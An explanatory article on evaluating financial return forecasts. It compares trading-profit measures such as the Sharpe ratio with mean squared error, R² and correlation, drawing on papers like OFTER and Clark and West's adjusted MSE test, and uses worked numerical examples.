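# Evaluating return forecasts by hypothetical trading

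## How is a return forecast scored by hypothetical trading?

A return forecast predicts how much the price of an asset, such as a share or a fund, will rise or fall over a coming day, week or month. Investment firms that build portfolios on such forecasts, and researchers in finance and machine learning who publish new forecasting methods, need a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Many papers on returns report how much money an imaginary trader would have made by following the forecast with a simple rule, instead of measuring how far the forecast missed. They assume that the trader pays no fees and can always buy or sell at the quoted price.

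The trades are hypothetical, and real trading costs might wipe out the profit, as most researchers who use the method know. In *Option Volume Imbalance as a predictor for equity market returns*, Michael, Cucuringu and Howison (2022) warn that their simulated strategy may be impossible to execute, and they treat its profit as "a measure of predictability across a number of stocks". Profit here serves the same purpose as an error score, but the two can rank the same forecasts differently because returns are mostly noise.

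### Scores that need no trading

The return on an asset over period $t$ is the percentage change in its price, $r_t = (P_t - P_{t-1})/P_{t-1}$. An excess return is the asset's return minus that of a benchmark, usually the whole market. The forecast of $r_t$, written $f_t$, is fixed before the period begins, and $T$ is the number of periods.

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared miss:

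$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t - f_t)^2$$

With returns in percent, the MSE comes out in squared percent, which means little until one compares it with the MSE of some simple alternative. Out-of-sample R² makes that comparison. If $b_t$ is a benchmark forecast, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - f_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - b_t)^2}$$

on data that played no part in fitting the model. A value of 0.01 means that the forecast lowers the MSE by 1 percent against the benchmark, and a negative value means that the benchmark was closer. The choice of benchmark varies. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses the average return over the same rolling window that trains the model, twelve months in its main set-up, while *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses the average of all returns up to that date. For daily returns a forecast of zero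 is a natural benchmark, because the average daily return is so small. Values that would look hopeless in other fields can matter here: *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2008 result by Campbell and Thompson that an R² as low as 1 percent can bring economically meaningful gains.

Correlation measures how closely forecast and return move together once their means are removed:

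$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)(r_t - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)^2}}$$

The correlation between forecasts and realized returns, which practitioners call the information coefficient, runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying every forecast by ten doesn't change it but would change the MSE a great deal.

The hit rate, or directional accuracy, is the share of periods in which $f_t$ and $r_t$ have the same sign. It ignores the sizes of both the forecast and the return, so a correct call on a quiet day counts as much as one on the day of a crash. *Principal Component Analysis and Hidden Markov Model for Forecasting Stock Returns* (Park, 2023) reports the hit rate of weekly forecasts for large American companies, alongside the results of trading on those forecasts.

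### Turning a forecast into a profit

A position is the amount a trader holds in an asset. A long position is a positive amount, which means the trader owns the asset and gains when its price rises. A short position is a negative amount, which means the trader sells borrowed shares, has to buy them back later, and gains when the price falls. Profit over a period is the position times the return, $\pi_t = w_t r_t$. If an asset falls by 2 percent, a one-dollar long position loses two cents and a one-dollar short position makes two cents.

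What remains is a rule that turns the forecast into a position. The sign strategy holds one dollar long if the forecast is positive and one dollar short if it is negative, $w_t = \text{sign}(f_t)$. The proportional strategy holds a position proportional to the forecast, $w_t = c f_t$, where the constant $c$ only sets the scale. (In *Breaking the Trend* (2025) the same two rules appear as "binary" and "linear".)

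Michael and colleagues use versions of both across many stocks. They stake either equal amounts on every stock or more where the signal is larger, and in both cases they rescale the stakes to add up to one dollar a day. The total stake is therefore the same on a day when all the signals are strong as on a day when all are weak. With a single asset, the proportional strategy would be the same as the sign strategy, since the whole dollar goes on that asset whatever the size of the forecast.

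Total profit depends on how much the trader stakes and how long the test lasts. The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, removes the stake by dividing average profit by its standard deviation:

$$\text{SR} = \sqrt{252}\times\frac{\text{mean}(\pi_t)}{\text{sd}(\pi_t)}$$

Doubling every position doubles both the average profit and its standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) can therefore compute it from profits in dollars without knowing the trader's capital. The factor $\sqrt{252}$, about 15.9, converts daily figures to a yearly scale. Over 252 trading days, the average profit grows by a factor of 252 and the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{252}$, provided that profits are uncorrelated from one day to the next. The trend-following model in *Breaking the Trend* has autocorrelated daily profits, which the usual scaling ignores.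 Sharpe's ratio also subtracts the interest rate on a safe asset from the average. Papers on daily trading often omit this term, as *A Linear Transportation L^p Distance for Pattern Recognition* (2020) does because the rate was close to zero in the period it covers.

A third figure, profit per dollar traded, is total profit divided by either the dollars bought and sold or the dollars held, depending on the paper. Authors usually give it in basis points (hundredths of one percent). An average of 4 basis points a day adds up to about 10 percent a year.

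### The OFTER procedure and its claim

*OFTER* (Michael, Cucuringu and Howison, 2023) describes the whole routine clearly. It presents a forecasting pipeline, Online Forecasting via Temporal Embedding Regression, that mainly looks for past days resembling today and averages what happened after them. The paper scores the pipeline's return forecasts as follows.

1. For each asset, forecast the next day's return in excess of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.
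2. Buy one dollar of the asset if the forecast is positive and sell one dollar short if it is negative. The size of the forecast plays no part.
3. Multiply each position by the excess return that followed and average across the $N$ assets, $\pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{sign}(f_{i,t})\,\tilde r_{i,t}$, where $\tilde r_{i,t}$ is the excess return. Ignore trading costs and any limit on how much the market could absorb.
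4. Over the test period, report the annualised Sharpe ratio and the average daily profit, which they call profit per dollar because the portfolio holds one dollar every day.
5. Repeat with only the largest forecasts. Portfolio Q1 holds every asset, Q2 the 80 percent with the largest forecasts in absolute size that day, and so on down to Q5, which holds the top 20 percent.

The fifth step recovers some of the information about forecast size that the second step discards. If large forecasts deserve more confidence than small ones, profit per dollar should rise from Q1 to Q5.

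Michael and colleagues ran the routine on ten exchange-traded funds, SPY and nine funds that each cover one sector of the market. For the best version of their pipeline, the average daily profit rose from 2.3 in Q1 to 3.8 in Q5. They give no unit, but presumably these are basis points, since a profit of 2.3 percent a day would be absurdly high. The Sharpe ratio fell from 1.62 in Q1 to 1.26 in Q5. A likely reason is that Q5 holds only two funds a day, so there is less averaging to smooth the result. Oddly, the set-up taken literally includes SPY's return in excess of SPY, which is always zero, so a tenth of each day's dollar in Q1 earns nothing. That would lower the profit per dollar by a tenth without changing the Sharpe ratio.

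Some of the rival methods lost money quite steadily. LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, had a Sharpe ratio of −1.19 in Q4. Without trading costs, a trader who took the opposite positions would have had a Sharpe ratio of +1.19, although nobody could have known in advance to do so. In their earlier study of options, the same three researchers count a significant loss as evidence of information, just as they do a significant profit.

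They justify scoring forecasts this way in one sentence, writing that because daily returns have a low signal-to-noise ratio, "standard metrics like Mean Squared Error and correlation, are considered unsuitable". They give no derivation or reference. The options study does argue against least-squares regression, on the grounds that predicting a direction is a nonlinear problem for which squared distance may be the wrong objective. It adds that a predictor whose sign always matches the return can still have a small R².

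A low signal-to-noise ratio cannot by itself be a reason to prefer profit to squared error, because the noise is in the return, and both measures depend on the return. The argument from the options study is better, but it concerns direction and size, and it would apply even to a series with hardly any noise. It is also a weak argument against correlation, which does not depend on the forecast's scale. The best-performing version of OFTER itself weights its inputs by their ordinary correlation with the return it predicts, and uses past profit only to choose among candidate models.

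Researchers in this area also disagree. *Symphony in the Latent Space* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) rejects the MSE for stock returns but recommends correlation in its place, and Cucuringu is a co-author of both papers. In its example against the MSE, Google returns 2 percent and Facebook 4 percent. One forecast is −1 percent for both stocks, and the other is +20 percent for Google and +40 percent for Facebook. The first has an MSE of 17 and the second 810, but only the second would have made money.

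### A five-day example

The same conflict can occur over five days with a single asset. Forecast A always has a size of 0.1 percent and the wrong sign, while forecast B always has a size of 3 percent and the right sign. The profits come from the sign strategy, and all figures are in percent.

| Day | Return | Forecast A | Profit from A | Forecast B | Profit from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
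| 2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −2.0 | +0.1 | −2.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| 5 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| Total profit | | | −4.5 | | +4.5 |

On day 1, forecast A is off by 1.1 and forecast B by 2.0, so their squared errors are 1.21 and 4.00. Averaged over the five days, the MSE is 1.376 for A and 4.786 for B. A is much better by this measure, but trading on it loses money every day.

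A forecast of zero has an MSE of 1.186, so against that benchmark both forecasts have a negative R², −0.16 for A and −3.04 for B. The hit rate is 0 percent for A and 100 percent for B, and the correlations are −0.87 and +0.87, so both measures rank B above A, as profit does. If B's forecasts are shrunk to 0.1 percent a day with their signs unchanged, B's MSE drops to 1.016, below that of both A and the zero forecast. B's only defect was the size of its forecasts, which does not affect the sign strategy's trades.

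This case is deliberately exaggerated. No sensible forecaster predicts moves of 3 percent a day for an asset that usually moves by less than 1 percent, and nobody gets the direction right every time. The case shows that the MSE and profit can disagree completely, but finding out how often this happens with forecasts that someone might really make requires a more realistic case.

### The running example

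Suppose that an asset's daily returns have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent, and that a forecast, also with mean zero, has a correlation of 0.02 with them. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, so both follow bell curves and the expected return rises linearly with the forecast. A correlation of 0.02 is small but in the usual range. The linear models that Wu and colleagues tested on five-day stock returns reached 0.011 on a universe of 800 stocks and 0.029 on a wider one.

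The signal-to-noise ratio puts a number on how little such a forecast captures. As in *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026), split the return into a predictable part and an unpredictable remainder, $r_t = m_t + \varepsilon_t$. The ratio is the variance of the first divided by the variance of the second. Under joint normality the standard deviation of the predictable part is the correlation times that of the return, here 0.02 × 1 percent, or 2 basis points. Its variance is 0.0004 in squared percent. The total variance is 1, so the remainder has 0.9996, and

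$$\frac{\text{Var}(m_t)}{\text{Var}(\varepsilon_t)} = \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{0.0004}{0.9996} \approx 0.0004$$

On a typical day, then, the forecast accounts for about 2 basis points of a move of about 100.

Other authors use the term for other quantities. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) divides a mean by a standard deviation, which gives a daily ratio of about 1/20 for a stock index with an average return of 0.05 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent. With standard deviations in place of variances, the ratio in the running example would be about 1/50. In *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026), the "signal-noise ratio" is a strategy's true Sharpe ratio, as opposed to the one estimated from data.

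### The t-statistic

When the signal is this weak, it is easy to mistake luck for skill. Wu and colleagues compare trading to betting on coin tosses. Someone who calls 51 percent of tosses correctly will make money in the long run, but someone guessing at random has roughly a 40 percent chance of doing better than that over 100 tosses.

The usual check on an average profit is its t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error. The standard error is the amount by which the average would typically vary from one sample to another, and for $T$ uncorrelated periods it is the standard deviation of profit divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Hence

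$$t = \frac{\text{mean}(\pi_t)}{\text{sd}(\pi_t)/\sqrt{T}} = \sqrt{T}\times\frac{\text{mean}(\pi_t)}{\text{sd}(\pi_t)}$$

The last fraction is the Sharpe ratio per period, not annualised. Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, notes that with exactly one year of daily data, the annualised Sharpe ratio equals the t-statistic. With more data, the t-statistic is the annualised ratio times the square root of the number of years. *LLMs for Time Series* (2024) uses fifteen years of data, so it multiplies the annualised ratio by the square root of 15. It counts a method as successful if the result exceeds 3, which requires an annualised Sharpe ratio above about 0.77.

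A high Sharpe ratio over a short period is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the five-day example, Forecast B has a daily ratio of 1.31, or about 21 annualised, but its t-statistic is only 2.9. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* puts the highest annualised ratio one should expect of a real strategy at around 2.5.

The same arithmetic applies to the OFTER results, which Michael and colleagues tested on the last 30 percent of 5,022 days of data, or about six years. Their best Q1 portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 and a t-statistic of about 4.0. For random forests, a rival method that averages many decision trees, the Sharpe ratio is 0.37 and the t-statistic is 0.9. A strategy with no real profit would do at least as well as the random forests about 18 percent of the time. This matches the p-value of 0.182 that they report from a test that adjusts for the fat tails of returns.

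## Why does mean squared error say little about weak forecasts?

The best possible forecast in the running example is the predictable part of the return, $m_t$, which has a standard deviation of 2 basis points. A forecaster who knew $m_t$ exactly every morning would have an MSE of 0.9996 in squared percent, against 1 for a forecaster who always predicted zero. The root mean squared error would fall from 1.0000 to 0.9998 percent, and R² would be 0.0004. A table with three decimals would show both root mean squared errors as 1.000.

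Suppose a trader uses the proportional strategy, $w_t = m_t$. The average profit is the average of $m_t r_t$, which equals the variance of $m_t$, or 0.0004. The standard deviation of profit is almost exactly the product of the standard deviations of $m_t$ and $r_t$, 0.02 × 1. The daily Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.02, and the yearly one is about 0.32. Sentana (2004), in *Least Squares Predictions and Mean-Variance Analysis*, shows that the exact ratio per period is $\rho/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ for an asset with an average return of zero. When the correlation $\rho$ is this small, the ratio is practically $\rho$.

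A Sharpe ratio of 0.32 is respectable for a single asset. *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) puts the yearly ratio of the American stock market since 1871 at 0.37. The trader's ratio would rise to about 1.0 with ten assets whose returns and forecasts were independent of one another.

Much of the contrast between an R² of 0.0004 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 comes from their units. R² is the square of the correlation and covers one day, while the Sharpe ratio grows with the correlation itself and covers a year. We also shouldn't expect a good return forecast to resemble the returns. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, give the extreme case of a series that is pure noise around zero, for which the best linear forecast is a flat line. Researchers could get used to reading small numbers, but MSE also contains a term that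 has nothing to do with whether the forecast is informative.

### Twice the profit minus the squared position

Expanding the square gives, for any single period,

$$r_t^2 - (r_t - f_t)^2 = 2f_t r_t - f_t^2$$

The left side is the squared error of a zero forecast minus the squared error of $f_t$, so it is the gain from using the forecast. On the right, $f_t r_t$ is the profit of a trader whose position equals the forecast, and $f_t^2$ is that position squared. Averaging over the test period,

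$$\text{MSE}_0 - \text{MSE}_f = 2\,\text{mean}(f_t r_t) - \text{mean}(f_t^2)$$

This is algebra, so it holds in any sample, whatever the distribution of returns. In the five-day example, forecast B had an MSE of 4.786, which is 3.6 worse than the 1.186 for a forecast of zero. A trader who used B's forecast of plus or minus 3 as a position would have made 2.7 a day on average. Twice that profit minus the squared position is 5.4 − 9 = −3.6, which matches the difference in MSE.

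Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, write the expected MSE in the same way and call the squared-position term the "leverage" of the strategy. They show that the average profit equals the average squared position when the forecast is the true conditional one. The gain in MSE, which is twice the average profit minus the average squared position, then equals the average profit. In the running example, it is 0.0008 − 0.0004 = 0.0004.

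Apart from the size of the returns themselves, MSE depends on the returns only through the profit term. The squared position depends only on the forecast, so it can be computed before any returns are known. This hardly matters for strong forecasts, but a weak forecast earns so little profit that a modest error in the forecast's size can outweigh that profit.

### MSE as an investor's utility

The squared-position term isn't arbitrary, however. Consider an investor with mean-variance preferences, who values a position at its expected profit minus a penalty proportional to its variance. Let $w_t$ be the position as a multiple of capital, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the return, and $\gamma$ the investor's risk aversion. The utility realised in one period is

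$$U_t = w_t r_t - \frac{\gamma}{2} w_t^2 \sigma^2$$

If the investor believes the forecast, the best position is the one that maximises $w_t f_t - \frac{\gamma}{2}w_t^2\sigma^2$, which is $w_t = f_t/(\gamma\sigma^2)$. Substituting this position gives

$$U_t = \frac{1}{2\gamma\sigma^2}\left(2f_t r_t - f_t^2\right)$$

which is the gain in squared error multiplied by a constant. When $\sigma^2$ is the average squared return over the test, average utility is simply $R^2/2\gamma$, with R² measured against a zero forecast. With another benchmark, such as the historical average, the difference in MSE is proportional to the difference in utility between an investor who follows the forecast and one who follows the benchmark.

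In the running example, an investor with a risk aversion of 1 takes positions with a standard deviation of twice their capital. The average profit is 4 basis points a day, and subtracting a risk penalty of 2 leaves 2, or about 5 percent a year. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 takes positions a third as large and gains about 1.7 percent a year after the penalty. MSE therefore has economic content, because it measures what a forecast is worth to someone who takes its size literally.

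Campbell and Thompson made a related calculation with real data and more realistic rules. Their investor had a risk aversion of 3, estimated the variance from the previous five years, and kept between 0 and 150 percent of capital in stocks. The utility gains were broadly consistent with the out-of-sample R² of the same forecasts. They differed in places, partly because a forecast of very high returns does not help an investor already at the 150 percent limit any further.

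The equivalence requires constant variance, fixed risk aversion and no trading costs. If the variance changes over time, the investor's utility weights each day's squared error by the inverse of that day's variance, so an error of a given size counts for more in calm periods. Ordinary MSE weights every squared error equally, so a few turbulent weeks can dominate it. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) objects more broadly that squared error ignores how a forecast becomes a decision and what the decision costs to carry out. That is right in general, and the mean-variance investor is the special case in which the position is a multiple of the forecast and trading is free.

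Maximising utility is also not quite the same as maximising the Sharpe ratio. Sentana shows that the least-squares forecast gives the best Sharpe ratio among linear rules when the predictors are normally distributed, the variance is constant and the asset's own Sharpe ratio is zero, as in the running example. If the asset's own ratio were 1 per period, a trader using the least-squares forecast would get a lower Sharpe ratio than one who held the asset. No stock market has a ratio close to 1 over a day or a month (the American market's has been 0.108 a month), so the difference is small for short horizons.

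More accurate forecasts may not produce a better portfolio when there are many assets. In *Lost in Translation*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024) built forecasts of controlled quality by mixing a rolling average of past returns with a small share, from 0 to 10 percent, of the return that actually followed. When they used these forecasts to time the American stock market, accuracy and the Sharpe ratio rose together. When they passed forecasts for industry portfolios to a mean-variance optimiser, the Sharpe ratio rose at first as that share increased, then fell or fluctuated because the forecasts became more variable and led to extreme positions.

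The blending shrinks every forecast error by the same fraction, so an investor with a fixed risk aversion and a fixed estimate of how the assets move together would have gained utility at every step. The poor result therefore presumably comes from how the optimiser scaled its positions, not from a flaw in squared error. No measure of forecast accuracy could have revealed that scaling problem.

### Two forecasts with the same R²

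An investor who takes forecasts literally has reason to care about the squared position, but a researcher looking for information in a forecast does not. Two faulty versions of the ideal forecast $m_t$ illustrate this. The oversized forecast is $3m_t$, and the noisy forecast is $m_t + n_t$, where $n_t$ is random noise, independent of everything else, with four times the variance of $m_t$.

For the oversized forecast, the profit term is 2 × 3 × 0.0004 = 0.0024 and the squared position averages 9 × 0.0004 = 0.0036. For the noisy forecast, the profit term stays at 0.0008, because the noise adds no profit on average, and the squared position averages 0.0004 + 0.0016 = 0.0020. Both gains are −0.0012. Because the variance of the return is 1, R² is also −0.0012 for both, and both root mean squared errors are 1.0006 percent.

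The table shows the results for an investor with a risk aversion of 1 who believes each forecast. Profit, penalty and utility are in basis points of capital per day.

| Forecast | R² | Average profit | Risk penalty | Utility | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | +0.0004 | 4 | 2 | +2 | 0.32 |
| Oversized | −0.0012 | 12 | 18 | −6 | 0.32 |
| Noisy | −0.0012 | 4 | 10 | −6 | 0.14 |

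Both investors would have been better off not trading, so MSE correctly ranks both forecasts below a forecast of zero and equal to each other. But their Sharpe ratios differ widely. Tripling every position leaves the ratio at 0.32. Noise makes the positions larger by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$ without adding profit, which cuts the ratio to 0.14.

Dividing the oversized forecast by three restores the ideal forecast and an R² of 0.0004. The best rescaling of the noisy forecast, dividing it by five, raises its R² to only 0.00008. Kelly and colleagues make the same point about a regression whose coefficient is many times too large. The error in scale pushes R² below zero without affecting the correlation between the forecast and the true expected return.

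If a forecaster multiplies the ideal forecast by $k$, R² is $(2k - k^2)\rho^2$, which falls to zero at $k = 2$. Adding noise to the ideal forecast also reduces R² to zero once the variance of the noise equals that of the signal. If the signal's standard deviation is 2 basis points, noise with the same small standard deviation is enough.

A standard way to separate a forecast's size from its information content is to regress the returns on the forecasts, a test that Diebold and Lopez attribute to Mincer and Zarnowitz. A forecast of the right size gives an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Here the slope would be a third for the oversized forecast and a fifth for the noisy one, so both are too large. Only the R² measures how much of the variation in returns each forecast explains once its size is corrected. It is 0.0004 for the oversized forecast and 0.00008 for the noisy one.

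### The Clark–West adjustment

Econometricians arrived at the squared-position term from another direction. Todd Clark and Kenneth West wanted to test whether a series such as the monthly change in an exchange rate is predictable at all. The usual procedure was to compare the MSE of a regression forecast with that of a forecast of zero. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, showed that this comparison favours zero. (A martingale difference is a series whose next value nobody can predict on average.)

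Suppose the series is unpredictable. The forecaster still has to estimate the regression from past data, and chance alone will make the estimated coefficients differ from zero, so the forecasts are pure noise. The average of $f_t r_t$ is close to zero, but the average of $f_t^2$ is positive, so the regression should have a higher MSE than a forecast of zero. In simulations with no predictability, using 120 months of data for each estimate and 144 forecasts, the regression had the higher MSE 90.3 percent of the time. A researcher who finds that a forecast of zero has the lower MSE has therefore learned little about whether the series is predictable.

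Clark and West's remedy is to add back the average squared forecast. With a zero benchmark,

$$\text{MSE}_0 - \left(\text{MSE}_f - \text{mean}(f_t^2)\right) = 2\,\text{mean}(f_t r_t)$$

Clark and West state this equality in their own notation, present it as a correction for estimation noise, and relate it to tests of whether one forecast contains information that another lacks. The corrected difference in MSE is exactly twice the average profit of the proportional strategy. Dividing by the standard error cancels the factor of two, so the Clark–West t-statistic equals the t-statistic of that strategy's profit. When positions are proportional to the forecast, researchers who dismiss MSE in favour of trading profit are therefore doing the same calculation as those who apply the Clark–West correction to MSE.

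Clark and West's *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (2006) extends the adjustment to any benchmark that is a simpler version of the model. The adjusted difference is the average of $2(r_t - b_t)(f_t - b_t)$, where $b_t$ is the benchmark forecast. In trading terms, the position is the model's forecast minus the benchmark forecast, and each unit of it earns the part of the return that the benchmark did not predict.

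The adjustment brings the test's false positive rate much closer to its intended level. A test at the 10 percent level should give a false positive 10 percent of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Across 48 sets of simulations in the 2006 paper, the median rate for one-step forecasts was under 1 percent for the plain MSE comparison and about 8 percent for the adjusted one.

The plain test is so conservative that it often misses real predictability. In the 2004 paper, Clark and West simulated exchange rates with a predictor that explains roughly 2.5 percent of the monthly variance. With 144 forecasts, the adjusted test detected this predictability 47.9 percent of the time and the plain test 8.7 percent. With 240 forecasts, the figures were 60.9 and 8.6 percent, so the extra eight years of data did not help the plain test.

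They then used differences in interest rates to forecast four real exchange rates against the dollar. A forecast of zero had a lower MSE than the model for the yen, the pound and the Swiss franc, but a higher one for the Canadian dollar. After the adjustment, the evidence of predictability was significant at the 5 percent level for the Canadian dollar and the Swiss franc. The model's forecast for the franc was therefore worse than zero by MSE, but its product with the exchange-rate change was significantly positive on average.

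In a paper by Kelly and colleagues, market-timing strategies make money despite a negative R². Lazarus (2022), discussing the paper, interprets this result as a version of Clark and West's point.

### What estimation costs

The running example has so far assumed that the forecaster knows the ideal forecast. A real forecaster would have to estimate it. In Clark and West's analysis, estimating a single number, such as the average return, from $R$ past observations raises the expected MSE by a fraction of about $1/R$, which is 1 percent with 100 observations.

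With one year of daily data, error in estimating the slope on one well-behaved predictor lowers the expected out-of-sample R² by about 1/252, or 0.0040. That is ten times the 0.0004 that the predictor would add if the slope were known. The expected R² is then about −0.0036, even though the predictor is genuine. The forecaster needs about 2,500 days of data, or ten years, just to match the accuracy of a forecast of zero.

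Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, derive the break-even condition more generally. With one extra predictor, forecasts break even when the sample size times the signal-to-noise ratio equals one, which again gives 2,500 days here. They use this condition to build a stricter test of whether a predictor is worth including. At the 10 percent level, the squared t-statistic must exceed 5.217, compared with 2.706 in the ordinary test.

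In *Boundaries of Predictability*, Torous and Valkanov (2000) prove a similar result for slow-moving predictors such as the dividend yield. When the signal-to-noise ratio is close enough to zero, forecasts from the correct model have no lower MSE than the plain average of past returns.

The unadjusted comparison has a fair defence. Campbell and Thompson know about the Clark–West correction but decline to use it because they want to find out whether regressions have delivered better forecasts than the historical average, not whether returns are predictable in principle. Estimation error harms an investor who acts on the forecasts, so a score that removed it would be misleading for that purpose. But a researcher who wants to know whether a signal exists would be wrong to leave it in.

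### 10,000 days against 40,000

Even with no estimation error, detecting a weak forecast from the plain difference in MSE takes a long time. For the ideal forecast, the daily profit of the proportional strategy has a mean of 0.0004 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so its expected t-statistic after $T$ days is about $0.02\sqrt{T}$. That reaches 2 after 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years.

The daily gain in squared error, $2m_t r_t - m_t^2$, has the same mean of 0.0004, but its standard deviation is about 0.04. The expected t-statistic is therefore $0.01\sqrt{T}$, which reaches 2 after 40,000 days, or almost 160 years. Nearly all the variation comes from $2m_t r_t$, because $m_t^2$ is tiny and steady. Subtracting $m_t^2$ halves the mean of $2m_t r_t$ but leaves the noise almost unchanged, so the test needs four times as much data as one based on $2m_t r_t$ alone. In Clark and West's simulations,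 too, the adjusted and unadjusted differences have virtually identical variances.

The handicap depends on the size of the forecast. For the ideal forecast multiplied by $k$, the expected t-statistic of the plain difference is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{2}\right)\rho\sqrt{T}$$

while that of profit is $\rho\sqrt{T}$ for every positive $k$. If the forecaster shrinks the forecast to a tenth of its ideal size, the plain difference needs only about 11,000 days. If the forecaster triples it, the t-statistic is negative, and after 40,000 days MSE would show it to be significantly worse than zero. The trader's Sharpe ratio would still be 0.32.

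Over shorter periods, the outcome depends largely on luck. After ten years of daily data, the ideal forecast has about a 31 percent chance of a higher MSE than a forecast of zero, and about a 16 percent chance of having lost money under the proportional strategy. In an earlier draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson likewise found that a variable that genuinely predicts returns, with a stable coefficient, is quite likely to do badly out of sample for an extended period.

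The factor of four between the two tests is the same for any weak signal, so *OFTER* is only partly right that noisy returns make MSE unsuitable. MSE is the less sensitive test because of its squared position term, and removing that term makes the two equally sensitive.

### How large an R² should one expect?

A reader who meets an R² of 0.0004 still needs some way to tell whether it is worth anything. Campbell and Thompson answer by comparing it with the squared Sharpe ratio of the asset itself. They split the excess return over a safe interest rate into an average, a predictable part and a shock:

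$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

An investor who cannot observe $x_t$ holds a constant position and earns an average of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the asset's Sharpe ratio per period. An investor who does observe $x_t$ holds $(\mu + x_t)/(\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ and earns

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

The difference between the two is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\,(1 + S^2)$$

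which for small values is close to $R^2/\gamma$. Dividing by $S^2/\gamma$ shows that the proportional increase in average return is close to $R^2/S^2$. A small R² is therefore valuable if the asset's squared Sharpe ratio is small as well, and over short periods it always is.

Campbell and Thompson's monthly example uses the ratio of smoothed past earnings to stock prices as the predictor. The monthly Sharpe ratio of American stocks is 0.108, and its square is 1.2 percent. The predictor's out-of-sample R² is 0.43 percent, which is 36 percent of that square, so an investor who used the predictor could have raised the average return by about a third. The increase is about 5.2 percentage points a year with a risk aversion of 1, and 1.7 with a risk aversion of 3. Campbell and Thompson point out that part of the extra return is compensation for taking more risk. In the earlier utility formula,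 the forecast was worth $R^2/2\gamma$, half of the extra return.

The shortcut is less accurate over longer periods. For annual data, dividing an R² of 7.9 percent by a squared Sharpe ratio of 11.8 percent gives the reported increase of 67 percent, but the exact formula gives 81 percent.

The same comparison works for daily data. If the American market's yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.374, its squared daily Sharpe ratio is about 0.00056. A daily forecast of the market with the running example's R² of 0.0004 would raise an investor's average return by about 72 percent and the investor's yearly Sharpe ratio from 0.37 to 0.49.

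*Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023) applies the method to a much stronger predictor, with an R² of 14.6 percent, and finds that the Sharpe ratio rises from 0.37 to 0.58. The 0.58 matches the square root of $(S^2+R^2)/(1-R^2)$, which is the average of the investor's squared Sharpe ratio at each date. This average leaves out the variation in profit that comes from changing the position. Sentana's formula for the strategy's whole record includes that variation and gives about 0.47 for the same inputs. At the daily R² of 0.0004, both formulas give 0.49.

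Campbell and Thompson also draw the opposite lesson, that a large R² should arouse suspicion, and they quote the saying "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" An R² of 1 percent is modest for monthly returns, but for the daily returns of a single asset it implies a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. An R² of 2.5 percent implies a ratio of about 2.5, roughly the highest that *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* considers believable for a real strategy.

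## When does correlation track profit, and when does it not?

Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a forecast, so it separates the two faulty forecasts that had the same R². The oversized forecast has the same correlation as the ideal forecast, 0.02, while noise lowers the other's to about 0.009. Multiplying these correlations by √252 gives 0.32 and 0.14, the two forecasts' yearly Sharpe ratios. This match follows from the assumptions of the running example.

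### The benchmark case

Let $x$ and $y$ be the forecast and the return, each divided by its standard deviation. If they are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, then

$$y = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$$

where $z$ is standard normal noise, independent of $x$. Multiplying by $x$ gives the profit of the proportional strategy, apart from a constant:

$$xy = \rho x^2 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,xz$$

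The average of $x^2$ is 1 and the average of $xz$ is zero, so the average profit is $\rho$. The variance of $x^2$ is 2, the variance of $xz$ is 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so the variance of profit is $2\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2) = 1+\rho^2$. Hence

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

This is Sentana's ratio, which Firoozye and Koshiyama (2019) derive for trading strategies in general in *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns*. They report that the yearly ratio for strategies on a single asset is usually 0.5 to 1.5, which corresponds to daily correlations of about 0.03 to 0.09.

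Under this formula, even a perfect forecast, with a correlation of 1, has a Sharpe ratio of only 0.707 per period, or about 11.2 a year with daily trading. The trader never loses, but profits vary a lot because they are proportional to the squared return, which is tiny on most days and very large on a few.

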